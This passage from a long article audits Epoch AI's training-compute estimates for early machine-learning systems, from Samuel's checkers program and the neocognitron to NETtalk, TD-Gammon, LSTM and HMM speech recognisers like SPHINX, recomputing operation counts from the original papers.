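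Epoch AI's figure almost certainly comes from the longer time. The 704 could perform up to 12,000 floating-point additions per second, and ten hours at that rate is 4.32 × 10⁸, which matches the listed 4.3 × 10⁸. Eight hours would give 3.5 × 10⁸. The calculation leaves no room for utilisation below 100%. (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* gives 12,000 as the number of multiplications per second, but multiplication on the 704 was slower than that.)

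This derivation is flawed because the program did very little floating-point arithmetic. It stored the board as a pattern of bits and found the available moves by shifting and comparing whole words of memory. Samuel restricted the weights to powers of two, and the program used shifts to multiply by small integers. By his timings, one routine took 408 microseconds to run 16 instructions, or about 39,000 instructions per second. At that rate, the machine would have carried out 1.4 × 10⁹ instructions in ten hours.

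Samuel's paper also has enough detail for an operation count. Scoring a position with 16 features took 7.5 milliseconds, and making a move took 1.5. If each position took about 10 milliseconds in total, the program examined some 3.6 million positions in ten hours. For each feature, it subtracted an earlier value, multiplied the difference by its weight and added the result to the score, which makes 48 operations per position. Over ten hours, that is 1.7 × 10⁸ operations, not counting those used to measure the features.

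Nearly all of this computation went into choosing moves. Only about 20 moves per game led to a change in the formula, or 560 in the 28 games, and each change took perhaps 100 operations.

| What the estimator counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Changes to the formula only | 6 × 10⁴ |
| Scoring positions and changing the formula | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| Ten hours at the 704's floating-point speed | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
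| All instructions in ten hours | 1.4 × 10⁹ |

Epoch AI's figure is a reasonable estimate despite the questionable method, because it is within a factor of about three of both neighbouring rows. The much lower count in the first row applies only if training compute excludes the compute used to play the games. That exclusion would be hard to defend, because the look-ahead during play produced the score that Alpha learned from.

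The entry name "Samuel Neural Checkers" is wrong, because the program had no neural network. Samuel opens the paper by distinguishing what he calls the neural-net approach to machine learning from a second approach, and says his experiments belong to the second. He considered it much more efficient, though the programmer had to start again for each new application.

### Nights on the test floor

Samuel had access to far more computer time than ten hours. In his conference talk *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalls that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer who spent company time on checkers, so he did most of the work in his own time. He got computer time because the program was a good test of a new machine and could run continuously. When IBM was building 704s, it often had several on the test floor at once, and the test crews worked two shifts. The crews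 let him run his program from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., occasionally on four machines at once, and in exchange he told them how the machines had behaved.

This is Samuel's own account, though he gave it about 25 years later. The 1959 paper partly supports it, since Samuel thanks the machine-room operators there for their willingness to run the program at all hours.

On a good night, Samuel had four machines for eight hours. Those 32 machine-hours are more than three times the ten hours behind Epoch AI's figure, and at the same rate of 12,000 operations per second they come to 1.4 × 10⁹ operations. Samuel does not say how many such nights he had or whether the machines ever worked on the same learning run. They may well have tested different versions of the program. The figure for the published result is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the whole project used, and it does not show that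 ten hours was all he could get.

### Pandemonium and ADALINE

In 1959, Oliver Selfridge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described Pandemonium as a set of "demons", small routines that each had one job. Some demons looked for features in the input. Each of the others represented one possible answer and "shouted" louder when more of its features were present, and a final demon chose the loudest. The system learned by making small changes to how much each feature counted and keeping those that helped. Selfridge also proposed replacing useless feature demons with new ones. The database entry is for a version that worked on Morse code, where hand-keyed dots and dashes vary in length.

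Its figure of 6.0 × 10⁸ operations is the hardest of the group to check. The IBM 704 would need 14 hours to perform that many at its floating-point speed, or a little over four hours at its instruction speed. The inputs were short strings of durations, so a count of operations would only be this high after a very long training run. It seems more likely that the figure was estimated from hardware time.

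Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford University built ADALINE (short for "adaptive linear neuron") as a single unit with 17 weights, one for each square of a four-by-four pattern and one that acted as an adjustable threshold. The weights were resistors with knobs, and a person could train the device by setting switches, reading a meter and turning the knobs. The perceptron's error-correction rule changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. Widrow and Hoff's rule compares the weighted sum with a target value and changes each weight in proportion to the difference, so ADALINE can keep learning from patterns it already classifies correctly.

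The weighted sum takes 17 multiplications and 16 additions, or 33 operations. If adjusting the weights takes about as many again, 100 patterns require 6,600 operations, the figure Epoch AI lists. Someone could complete Widrow and Hoff's training session by hand in an afternoon. By the listed figures, it used about 100,000 times less compute than the perceptrons Rosenblatt's group had simulated on a mainframe three months earlier, although both systems were learning to sort simple patterns.

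The few figures for the rest of the 1960s are also low. The database lists a Bell Laboratories pattern classifier of 1962 at 1.6 × 10⁶ operations, an IBM reader of printed characters from 1963 at 2.2 × 10⁷, a Purdue University reinforcement learner of 1965 at 1.1 × 10⁶, and an IBM system for verifying speakers from 1966 at 1.1 × 10⁸. The next figure is from 1975, although the database lists four systems from the years between without their training compute.

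### The cognitron and the neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, wanted a network with several layers that could organise itself. The perceptron's rule could not train more than one layer, because it could not identify which earlier connections had caused a mistake. Fukushima's cognitron of 1975 learned without being given right answers. When the network was shown a pattern, only the unit that responded most strongly in each neighbourhood reinforced its connections to the active units below. With repetition, different units came to respond to different features. Fukushima tested the design by simulating it on a digital computer.

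Epoch AI gives the cognitron 5.2 × 10⁶ operations. If Fukushima showed the network about a hundred patterns, as he did with its successor, that corresponds to about 26,000 connections. Epoch AI lists the cognitron's organisation as "Biological Cybernetics", the journal that published the paper.

The cognitron treated the same shape in a new position as a new pattern. Fukushima solved this problem in 1980 with the neocognitron. He arranged its units in sheets, and all the units in a sheet responded to the same feature in different places. During training, units competed to respond most strongly. The winner's connections were strengthened, and the other units in its sheet received the same change. After each set of sheets, another layer responded if the feature was anywhere within a small region. The digit readers that LeCun's group built in 1989 have the same general design but learn by back-propagation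 instead of competition.

The neocognitron's training compute is one of the best-supported figures in the table. Fukushima's 1980 network had a 16-by-16 input, 24 sheets in each later layer, and about 1.2 million connections, so one forward pass takes about 2.4 million operations. He trained it by showing it each of five digits, 0 to 4, 20 times. Those 100 passes come to about 2.4 × 10⁸ operations, close to the 2.7 × 10⁸ that Epoch AI lists.

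This count includes only forward passes. The factor of 3 in the back-propagation formula does not apply here, because there is no backward pass and learning requires arithmetic only for the connections of the winning units.

### Balancing a pole

Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson at the University of Massachusetts published ASE+ACE in 1983. It learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. The learning system, cart and pole were all simulated on a computer. The system divided the possible situations into 162 "boxes" according to the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole. The University of Edinburgh's Boxes program of 1968 had used the same idea on the same task, but Epoch AI has no compute figure for it.

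The system is named after its two learning parts, each with one weight per box. The associative search element (ASE) chose the push. The adaptive critic element (ACE) learned to predict failure, so the system could learn from a push that made failure more likely without waiting for the pole to fall. Both parts kept a fading record of recently visited boxes, and when the prediction changed, they adjusted the weights for all of those boxes.

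Two parts with 162 weights each make 324 weights. At two operations per weight per step, 500,000 steps take 3.24 × 10⁸ operations, which again matches the listed figure. Counting two operations per weight is a rough convention. Only one box is active at a time, so choosing a push requires looking up one weight instead of adding up 162 products, but updating the fading records and the weights can take more than two operations for each recently visited box.

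At 3.2 × 10⁸, the figure is still below the one for the 1960 perceptron paper, and comparisons like this make compute look flat from 1960 to 1986. But the researchers capped each run at 500,000 steps, equivalent to less than three hours of balancing, and ended it sooner if the system failed 100 times. A run in which the system learned poorly could therefore use much less compute than one in which it kept the pole up.

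## Networks trained by back-propagation, from 1986 to the late 1990s

Back-propagation can train every layer of a network, which the perceptron's rule could not. Several people had derived versions of it before, but it spread only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it with a few small demonstrations in 1986. It also makes training compute easier to estimate, since one formula covers most of the well-known networks of the following decade.

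### What a training step computes

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, set out the procedure for NETtalk, their network for reading English aloud. In the forward pass, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns the total into an output between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped curve. The backward pass then gives every unit an error signal. For an output unit, it is:

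error signal = (right answer − output) × slope of the curve

The slope equals output × (1 − output), so it is largest when the output is 0.5 and close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. A hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the outputs, has no target output, so the program calculates its error signal from those of the units it feeds. The program multiplies each of those signals by the weight of the connection, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's slope. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit.

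Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 and should give 1. Its slope is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error signal is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds it through a weight of 2. The correction to that weight is proportional to 0.032 × 0.5 = 0.016. If the hidden unit feeds no other unit, its slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its error signal is 2 × 0.032 × 0.25, which also happens to be 0.016. The program uses this error signal to correct the weights one layer down.

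Each connection requires one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each followed by an addition. The standard formula therefore uses six operations per connection, three times as many as the forward pass alone.

Back-propagation takes little compute. Without it, a program could find the same corrections by changing one weight slightly, running the network again to measure the change in error, and repeating this for every weight. NETtalk has 18,629 weights, so this would take 18,629 extra forward passes per example instead of the equivalent of two.

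In small networks, where most connections are in the first layer, two departures from the formula roughly cancel. The first layer does not have to compute error signals for the units below it, which saves a third of its computation, but updating the weights after every example adds about the same amount back. Sevilla and colleagues therefore estimate that the backward pass of such a layer takes as much computation as two forward passes.

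### The 1986 demonstrations

Epoch AI lists the training compute for the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP. The paper has two main demonstrations, and this figure can only be for the larger one.

The smaller network, with six inputs, two hidden units and one output, learned to recognise whether a row of six bits was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. With 14 connections, that is 7.7 × 10⁶ operations.

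The larger network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name the right relative. It had 24 inputs for people, 12 for relationships, three hidden layers and 24 outputs, with 576 connections. The researchers trained it for 1,500 passes on 100 of the 104 facts and kept the other four for testing. That training takes 5.2 × 10⁸ operations, a little below the listed figure. Hinton had described the same task in a conference paper two months earlier, which the database lists separately at 3.9 × 10⁸ operations.

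These totals are no higher than those for the learning programs of 1959 and 1960. The IBM 704 that ran Samuel's checkers program would have needed about 12 hours to train the family-trees network at 12,000 floating-point operations per second, or somewhat longer because it multiplied more slowly than it added. A single run was therefore possible 25 years earlier. Developing the method would have taken many runs, but slow computers alone don't explain the delay.

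### NETtalk

NETtalk turned written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech, which a commercial speech synthesiser then played. The text moved through a seven-letter window one letter at a time, and at each step the network had to pronounce the middle letter. Each position in the window had 29 input units, and the resulting 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs describing the sound, the stress and the syllable boundaries.

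The standard network has 18,320 connections. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's total of 18,629 weights also includes one adjustable threshold for each of the 309 units. In the first experiment, the network learned from 1,024 words of transcribed speech by a child in the first year of school. After 50 passes through these words, it chose the right phoneme 95% of the time. Without further training, it was right 78% of the time on the next 439 words from the same child.

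The paper does not give the number of letters. Assuming five per word, counting the space, 50 passes cover 256,000 letters. At six operations per connection per letter, training comes to 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

The reported training speed supports the estimate of 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. On a VAX 11/780, a common minicomputer of the time, the program processed about two letters per second when training a network of 10,000 weights. At six operations per weight for each letter, the machine sustained about 120,000 FLOP/s, and training would take 2.7 days. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that it took "a few days".

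The details of the program also make little difference to the estimate. The program kept a running average of each weight's correction and changed the weights after every word. Counting those steps, and leaving out the error signals that the input layer does not need, gives about 5.6 operations per connection instead of 6. Only seven of the 203 inputs are active at once, so a program written to save time could have skipped the multiplications by zero, removing more than half of the arithmetic.

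Epoch AI has a second entry for NETtalk, trained on a dictionary, with the same figure of 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. This fits the standard network after about 50 passes through the 1,000 most common English words, but it is too low for the paper's experiments with the full dictionary of 20,012 words. In those experiments, a network with 120 hidden units made five passes, and a network with two layers of 80 hidden units made 11. At seven letters per word, those passes alone take about 1.2 × 10¹¹ and 2.3 × 10¹¹ operations, four and eight times the listed figure. On the VAX they would have taken 11 and 22 days.

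Sejnowski and Rosenberg also varied the network's size, which makes the paper unusually informative about how much extra compute could improve results. They chose a seven-letter window partly because their computers limited them to small networks. The results below are for the 1,000 common words.

| Network | Connections | Correct phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden units | 5,278 | 82%, with no further improvement |
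| 80 hidden units | 18,320 | 95% after 55 passes |
| Two layers of 80 hidden units | 24,720 | 97% after 55 passes |
| 120 hidden units | 27,480 | 98% at best |
| 80 hidden units, 11-letter window | 27,600 | 97.5% after 55 passes |

Widening the window from 7 to 11 letters raised the compute per letter by half and halved the errors. Extra passes could not halve the errors of the network without hidden units, no matter how many were run. More data helped with unfamiliar words. The 120-unit network pronounced 77% of the full dictionary's phonemes correctly after learning only the common words, and 90% after five passes through the full dictionary.

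The error rate fell as a power of the number of training words, so halving it always required multiplying the length of training by the same factor. The text became understandable after 10 passes, and the other 40 reduced the remaining errors.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN in 1988 to steer a converted van along a road. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 × 32 points and one unit for the road's brightness in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units. Of the 46 outputs, 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and one carried the brightness signal to the next step.

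Pomerleau trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road images because gathering a varied collection of real ones would have been laborious. Forty passes through these images with 36,627 connections come to 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. ALVINN had twice as many connections as NETtalk but used less than half as much compute, because it processed only 48,000 examples.

ALVINN is in both of the early datasets, and OpenAI names it on the chart of older systems. Epoch AI's current table omits it, so a trend fitted to that table lacks one of the better-documented networks of the 1980s. Pomerleau later reduced the hidden layer to about five units and trained the network on real images while a person drove. Training took only a few minutes, so this version needed much less compute than the original.

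### How TD-Gammon learned

Gerald Tesauro at IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why deep search, the usual method for chess, does not suit backgammon. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. The program therefore had to judge positions well without much searching.

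TD-Gammon's network took a board position and estimated the chances of four outcomes, a normal or a double-value win for either side. For every roll during training, the network scored each position a legal move could reach, and the program played the move with the best score. The program played both sides this way from the first game, when the weights were random and the play was terrible.

Back-propagation needs a right answer for each example, and self-play does not supply one until the game ends. Tesauro used a rule called temporal-difference learning, which treats the network's next estimate as a stand-in:

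weight change = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Yₜ is the estimate after move t, and gₜ, computed by the backward pass, measures how that estimate would respond to a small change in each weight. The learning rate α is a small constant. Suppose the estimate of White's chance of winning rises from 0.55 to 0.60 after a move. The earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program adjusts the weights to raise it. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction also applies to the estimates before that one. If λ is 0.7, the 0.55 estimate gets the full correction, the estimate one move earlier gets 70% of it, and the one before that gets 49%.

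After the last move, the result of the game replaces the next estimate as the target. At first this is the only reliable information the network gets. As it learns to judge positions near the end, those judgements become useful targets for slightly earlier positions, and over thousands of games the improvement spreads back to the opening. Samuel's checkers program had also learned by comparing successive scores, but it never used the result of a game to correct them.

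### Two counts for TD-Gammon

Epoch AI lists TD-Gammon at 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP and dates it May 1992. Determining what this figure covers requires the size of the network and the number of training games. Both grew from version to version, and the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon* gives them for each one.

The counts below assume 198 inputs, 55 moves per game and 20 candidate moves per roll. For each position played, the lower count includes the usual three forward passes' worth of arithmetic, and the higher count includes 22 because it also covers choosing among the candidate moves.

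| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Without candidate moves | With candidate moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (1991) | 40 | 200,000 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | 300,000 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2.0 (1992) | 80 | 800,000 | 4.3 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10¹³ |
| 2.1 (1993) | 80 | 1.5 million | 8.0 × 10¹² | 5.9 × 10¹³ |
| 3.1 (1998) | 160 | over 6 million | over 6.4 × 10¹³ | over 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |

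Epoch AI's figure is closest to the count for version 1.0 that includes the candidate moves. Two features of the program can explain the remaining gap. From version 1.0 on, Tesauro gave the network extra inputs for concepts that experts use, such as the strength of a blockade, and these add connections. The early versions also used a λ above zero, which requires keeping a running record for every weight. According to *TD-Gammon*, Tesauro halved the compute after 1992 by setting λ to zero. Doubling the count for version 1.0 gives 2.3 × 10¹³, so Epoch AI's figure lies between the original count and the doubled one.

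Epoch AI's figure may instead come from OpenAI's chart, which shows version 2.1. In that case, it must leave out the candidate moves, and it would still be about twice the count. Version 2.1 played five times as many games as version 1.0, while including the candidate moves multiplies a count by about seven. These two factors are similar, so arithmetic alone is not enough to identify which version the figure describes. The date favours version 1.0, since version 2.1 did not exist in May 1992.

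Fifty-five moves is too low for the first games, because Tesauro reports that games between random players often lasted several hundred moves and sometimes several thousand. But the network learned basic tactics within a few thousand games, and even if the first 1,000 games averaged 1,000 moves, they would add only 6% to the total for version 1.0. The number of hidden units in version 2.0 is a larger source of uncertainty. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning gives 40 instead of 80, which would halve both counts.

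Tesauro trained the program on IBM workstations. If such a machine sustained ten million FLOP/s, which would have been good for 1991, training would have taken two weeks for version 1.0 and nearly ten weeks for version 2.1, including the evaluation of candidate moves.

Version 3.1 has no entry in Epoch AI's table. By either count, it used more compute than any system the table lists before 2000. With the candidate moves included, it used about 15 times the highest figure listed for those systems. Adding it would change a trend based on the most compute-intensive systems of the 1990s.

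### What the extra games bought

Version 0.0 had no backgammon knowledge beyond the rules and the raw position of the pieces. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which was trained on recorded expert games and used the expert-designed inputs. In an earlier conference paper, Tesauro reports that self-taught networks outperformed comparable networks trained on a very large set of expert examples. Combining self-play with the expert inputs produced version 1.0, which was stronger than any previous backgammon program.

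Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a single point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These are short series for a game with dice. Apart from the change in training, version 2.0 also looked one turn further ahead when it played, which uses compute during the game instead of during training.

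Later versions help to separate the two. Version 3.0 had the same 80 hidden units and the same number of training games as version 2.1 but searched still deeper, and *TD-Gammon* puts the gain at 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. Robertie had estimated that version 1.0 was 0.2 to 0.25 points per game behind the best human players, so this was a substantial improvement without more training compute. Training the same network on more games would not have achieved it, because the network stopped improving after about 1.5 million games. For version 3.1, Tesauro doubled the hidden layer and at least quadrupled the number of games.

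Tesauro contrasted this approach with the deep searches of chess programs, describing TD-Gammon as using "massive computing power for extensive off-line training". Among the period's best-known game programs, Deep Blue did nearly all of its computing during the game, while TD-Gammon did most of its computing beforehand, in training.

### LSTM and long sequences

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, in 1997. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds some of its outputs back in at the next step. To train a recurrent network by back-propagation, a program sends the error signal backwards through the time steps as well as the layers. Each step multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the S-shaped curve, which is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, the signal shrinks to less than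 a millionth after ten steps, so the network cannot learn that something at the start of a long sequence matters at the end.

An LSTM memory cell adds new input to a stored value, so the error signal can pass through that value without shrinking. Units called gates learn when to let information into the cell and when to let it out.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the design on artificial tasks that required a long memory. In the "adding problem", the network received a sequence of random numbers, two of which were marked, and had to output the sum of those two at the end. A program could generate as many sequences as needed.

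Epoch AI lists LSTM at 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, the highest figure in its table before 2000 and more than ten times that of LeNet-5, a digit reader that banks could use. But the individual LSTM experiments used less compute. For the longest version of the adding problem, a network with 93 weights needed 853,000 sequences of at least 1,000 steps. At six operations per weight per step, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. In another task, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence through 1,000 steps of distracting symbols. The largest network had 6,064 weights and needed 49,000 sequences, or about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP.

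Even the larger count is only about one-eighteenth of the listed figure. The original learning procedure may take somewhat more than six operations per weight, but not enough to explain the difference. Epoch AI's figure might be the total for several experiments, each repeated from different starting weights, which would depart from the usual convention of counting one final run. By that convention, LSTM used slightly less compute than LeNet-5.

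### Larger networks or more examples

The operation count is the product of the network's size and the number of examples it processes, so increasing either one increases compute.

| Network | Connections | Examples processed | Operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees, 1986 | 576 | 150,000 | 5.2 × 10⁸ |
| NETtalk, 1987 | 18,320 | 256,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| ALVINN, 1988 | 36,627 | 48,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
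| TD-Gammon 1.0, 1991 | 16,160 | 16.5 million | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| LSTM, largest distractor task, 1997 | 6,064 | 49 million | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 340,908 | 1.2 million | 2.5 × 10¹² |

NETtalk used more compute than the family trees network, nearly all of it because its network was larger. TD-Gammon used about 400 times as much compute as NETtalk, although its network was slightly smaller. It processed 64 times as many examples, and choosing moves multiplied the compute by another factor of seven. LSTM's network was even smaller, and each of its examples was a single time step.

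TD-Gammon and LSTM could use so many examples because a computer generated them automatically. NETtalk needed a phonetic transcription for every word, with each letter matched to a sound, and LeNet-5 needed a correct label for every digit. Training repeatedly on the same small set gives diminishing returns, as NETtalk's learning curve illustrates. In these cases, the supply of labelled data could limit a training run before computing power did.

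The landmark systems also make typical compute use look higher than it was. Epoch AI's table gives compute figures for 15 systems from 1992 to 1998. Their median is 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, one-fortieth of TD-Gammon's total. Five of the 15 used less compute than NETtalk had in 1987.

The lowest figure is 5.3 × 10⁷, for a 1992 network at the National Cancer Institute that predicted how cancer drugs work. TD-Gammon's figure for the same year is about 340,000 times higher. JPMAX, from 1994, is listed at 8.1 × 10⁷, below the 1986 family-tree network. A small training run could still produce influential work. System 11, an influential face detector that Carnegie Mellon researchers presented in 1996, has a figure of 2.6 × 10¹⁰, slightly less than NETtalk's.

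## Statistical and neural models of speech and language

Most speech recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s were hidden Markov models, not neural networks. They learned from data, so training them took compute. But they were not trained with back-propagation, so the formula of six operations per connection does not apply.

### Hidden Markov models

A recogniser first cuts a recording into frames, usually one every 10 milliseconds, and describes the sound in each frame with a few numbers. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats these frames as the output of a chain of states. Each phone, a basic sound such as the "t" in "two", has a few states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the model either stays in the same state or moves to a later one.

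The model's adjustable values are probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance of staying in a state or moving to another, and so determine how long sounds tend to last. Output probabilities give the chance that a state produces a particular kind of sound. The states are "hidden" because nothing in a recording marks where one phone ends and the next begins.

A program recognises speech by searching for the words whose chain of states best accounts for the frames. James Baker, Frederick Jelinek and their colleagues at IBM pioneered this approach in the 1970s, and the basic method changed little over the next twenty years.

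### Training by the Baum-Welch algorithm

If every frame were labeled with its state, training would be a matter of counting. The probability of moving from state i to state j would be the number of such moves divided by the number of frames spent in state i. Because the frames are not labeled, the Baum-Welch (or forward-backward) algorithm uses fractional counts instead. It needs only recordings and their transcripts.

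For each sentence, the program joins the models of its phones into one long chain. It then works through the frames from first to last, calculating a forward probability for every state:

αₜ(j) = bⱼ(xₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and bⱼ(xₜ) is the probability that state j produces the sound in frame t. The result αₜ(j) is the probability of hearing the first t frames and being in state j at the end of them. A second calculation runs from the last frame to the first and gives βₜ(i), the probability of all the later frames if the chain is in state i at frame t:

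βₜ(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bⱼ(xₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j)

Multiplying the two gives the probability that the chain made a particular move at a particular moment:

chance of moving from i to j after frame t = αₜ(i) aᵢⱼ bⱼ(xₜ₊₁) βₜ₊₁(j) ÷ probability of the whole sentence

If the chance of a move is 0.7, the program adds 0.7 to the count for that move. After going through all the sentences, it divides the counts to get new probabilities and starts again. ISIP's *Lecture 24*, from a university course on speech recognition, presents the procedure as a case of expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model to them. The lecture also covers Viterbi training, a variant that takes less computation and keeps only the most likely path through the states.

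The number of possible paths through a sentence is astronomical, but the forward and backward calculations cover all of them with one small step per transition and frame. The forward step takes about three operations, the backward step three more, and updating the counts about four. One pass through a sentence therefore takes:

operations ≈ 10 × transitions × frames

In a speech model, most states lead to only two or three others, so the number of transitions grows in proportion to N, the number of states in the chain, rather than to N², as it would if every state could follow every other. A sentence twice as long has twice as many transitions and twice as many frames, so it takes four times the compute.

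### An estimate for SPHINX

Carnegie Mellon University's SPHINX was one of the first systems to recognise continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Hwang, 1989) gives most of the inputs needed to estimate its training compute. The training set was 4,200 sentences read by 105 people, with a frame every 10 milliseconds. The remaining inputs below are assumptions.

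| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,200 | Published |
| Frames per sentence | 350 | Assumes 3.5 seconds of speech |
| Phones per sentence | 35 | Assumes about nine words of four phones |
| Transitions per phone | 12 | Assumed |
| Operations per transition and frame | 10 | Counted above |

The product is 6.2 × 10⁹ operations per pass. SPHINX's developers first made two passes to train models of 48 phones. They then trained a separate model for each phone in each context, since a "t" sounds different after "s" than before "r". This gave 7,057 models, called triphones, and they merged similar ones to leave 1,000. If we also assume two passes for the triphones and two for the merged models, all six passes take 3.7 × 10¹⁰ operations.

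Preparing the sounds took about as much arithmetic as training on them. For each frame, SPHINX replaced each of three sets of measurements with the nearest of 256 standard patterns. Comparing 26 numbers with 256 patterns at three operations each takes about 20,000 operations per frame, or 2.9 × 10¹⁰ for the whole training set. In a final stage, SPHINX ran recognition on the training sentences and adjusted the models to correct its mistakes. The recognition search probably added a few times 10¹⁰ operations.

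The total for SPHINX is about 10¹¹ operations. Any of the assumptions could be off by a factor of two, and a program that skipped very unlikely states would need fewer operations, but the order of magnitude should hold. This is a few times the compute used for NETtalk in 1987, and it falls between the totals for the two 1989 digit readers, 6.5 × 10¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10¹¹.

Each sentence uses only the models of its own phones, so the compute per pass hardly depends on how many models the system has. The usual shortcut of multiplying parameters by examples would therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of more than 3,000. The 1,000 merged models hold about 2.3 million output probabilities, and six operations per probability per frame would come to 2 × 10¹³ operations per pass.

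Some of the largest improvements in SPHINX required almost no extra arithmetic per pass. Without a grammar to limit the choice of words, merged triphones raised its word accuracy from 59% to 73%, and modelling the joins between words raised it to 78%. The amount of training data limited the number of models. Lee and colleagues varied the number of training speakers from 30 to 105 and found that the best number of models rose with the number of speakers.

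### Larger recognisers that the datasets omit

SPHINX's successor, SPHINX-II, moved from naval queries to text from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Applying SPHINX-II to the DARPA Wall Street Journal CSR Task* (Alleva, Hon and colleagues) describes a training set of 7,240 utterances and 16,713 triphones, which shared 6,255 output distributions. If a newspaper sentence lasts 7.5 seconds and has 75 phones, one pass takes 4.9 × 10¹⁰ operations, eight times as many as for SPHINX. Most of the increase comes from longer sentences. SPHINX-II also replaced SPHINX's table look-ups with blends of several patterns, which may have doubled this total.

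Recognition took far more computation per frame than a training pass. SPHINX-II at first took 167 times as long to recognise a sentence as a person took to say it, and its developers cut this to 40 times, or 0.4 seconds per frame. Even a workstation that sustained only three million operations per second would perform over a million operations in that time, compared with about 9,000 per frame in a training pass. At 0.4 seconds per frame, the 1,200 test utterances would have taken one machine about 100 hours.

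By the 2000s, HMM training sets were hundreds of times larger. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues (2006) report that IBM trained every component of its recogniser on 2,100 hours of speech, or about 760 million frames. Its output probabilities came from Gaussians, bell-shaped distributions over the measured values. If each frame had 40 measurements, a Gaussian of the kind IBM used would take about 3,300 operations per frame. If the program evaluated and updated 100 Gaussians per frame and training took ten passes, the total would be 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. This estimate is much weaker than the one for SPHINX, since only the hours of speech are known, but it suggests that training compute grew by about four orders of magnitude in 17 years.

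None of these systems is in the compute datasets. Epoch AI's table lists no HMM speech recogniser from before 2010, even without a compute figure, and both speech systems on OpenAI's chart of older results are neural networks. The trends fitted to this data therefore mostly describe neural networks, although the leading speech recognisers of the period used other methods.

The gap also makes it look as if speech research used little compute. The entry in Epoch AI's table most comparable to SPHINX is a 1988 speech network from McGill University, at 3.0 × 10⁸ operations, about 300 times less than the estimate for SPHINX. Adding SPHINX would probably not change the record for 1989, because the AT&T digit reader with 98,442 connections used slightly more compute. The omissions matter more from the late 1990s on, when speech researchers had more training data than almost anyone else in machine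 learning.

### Neural networks inside speech recognisers

Some researchers kept the HMM but had a neural network supply its output probabilities. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes one such system, built by SPRACH, a European and American consortium. The network estimates the probability of each phone from a few neighbouring frames. Dividing that probability by the phone's share of all frames gives the quantity the HMM needs. If the network gives "t" a probability of 0.3 and 6% of all frames are "t", the result is 5, which means the sound is five times as likely under "t" as on average.

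To train the network by back-propagation, the researchers needed a phone label for every frame. They used an existing recogniser to align each recording with its transcript, trained a new network on those labels, and then used the improved system to align the recordings again. This removed the need for hand labelling, which had limited networks such as NETtalk. A compute estimate for the final run therefore leaves out the training of the earlier networks that helped to make its labels.

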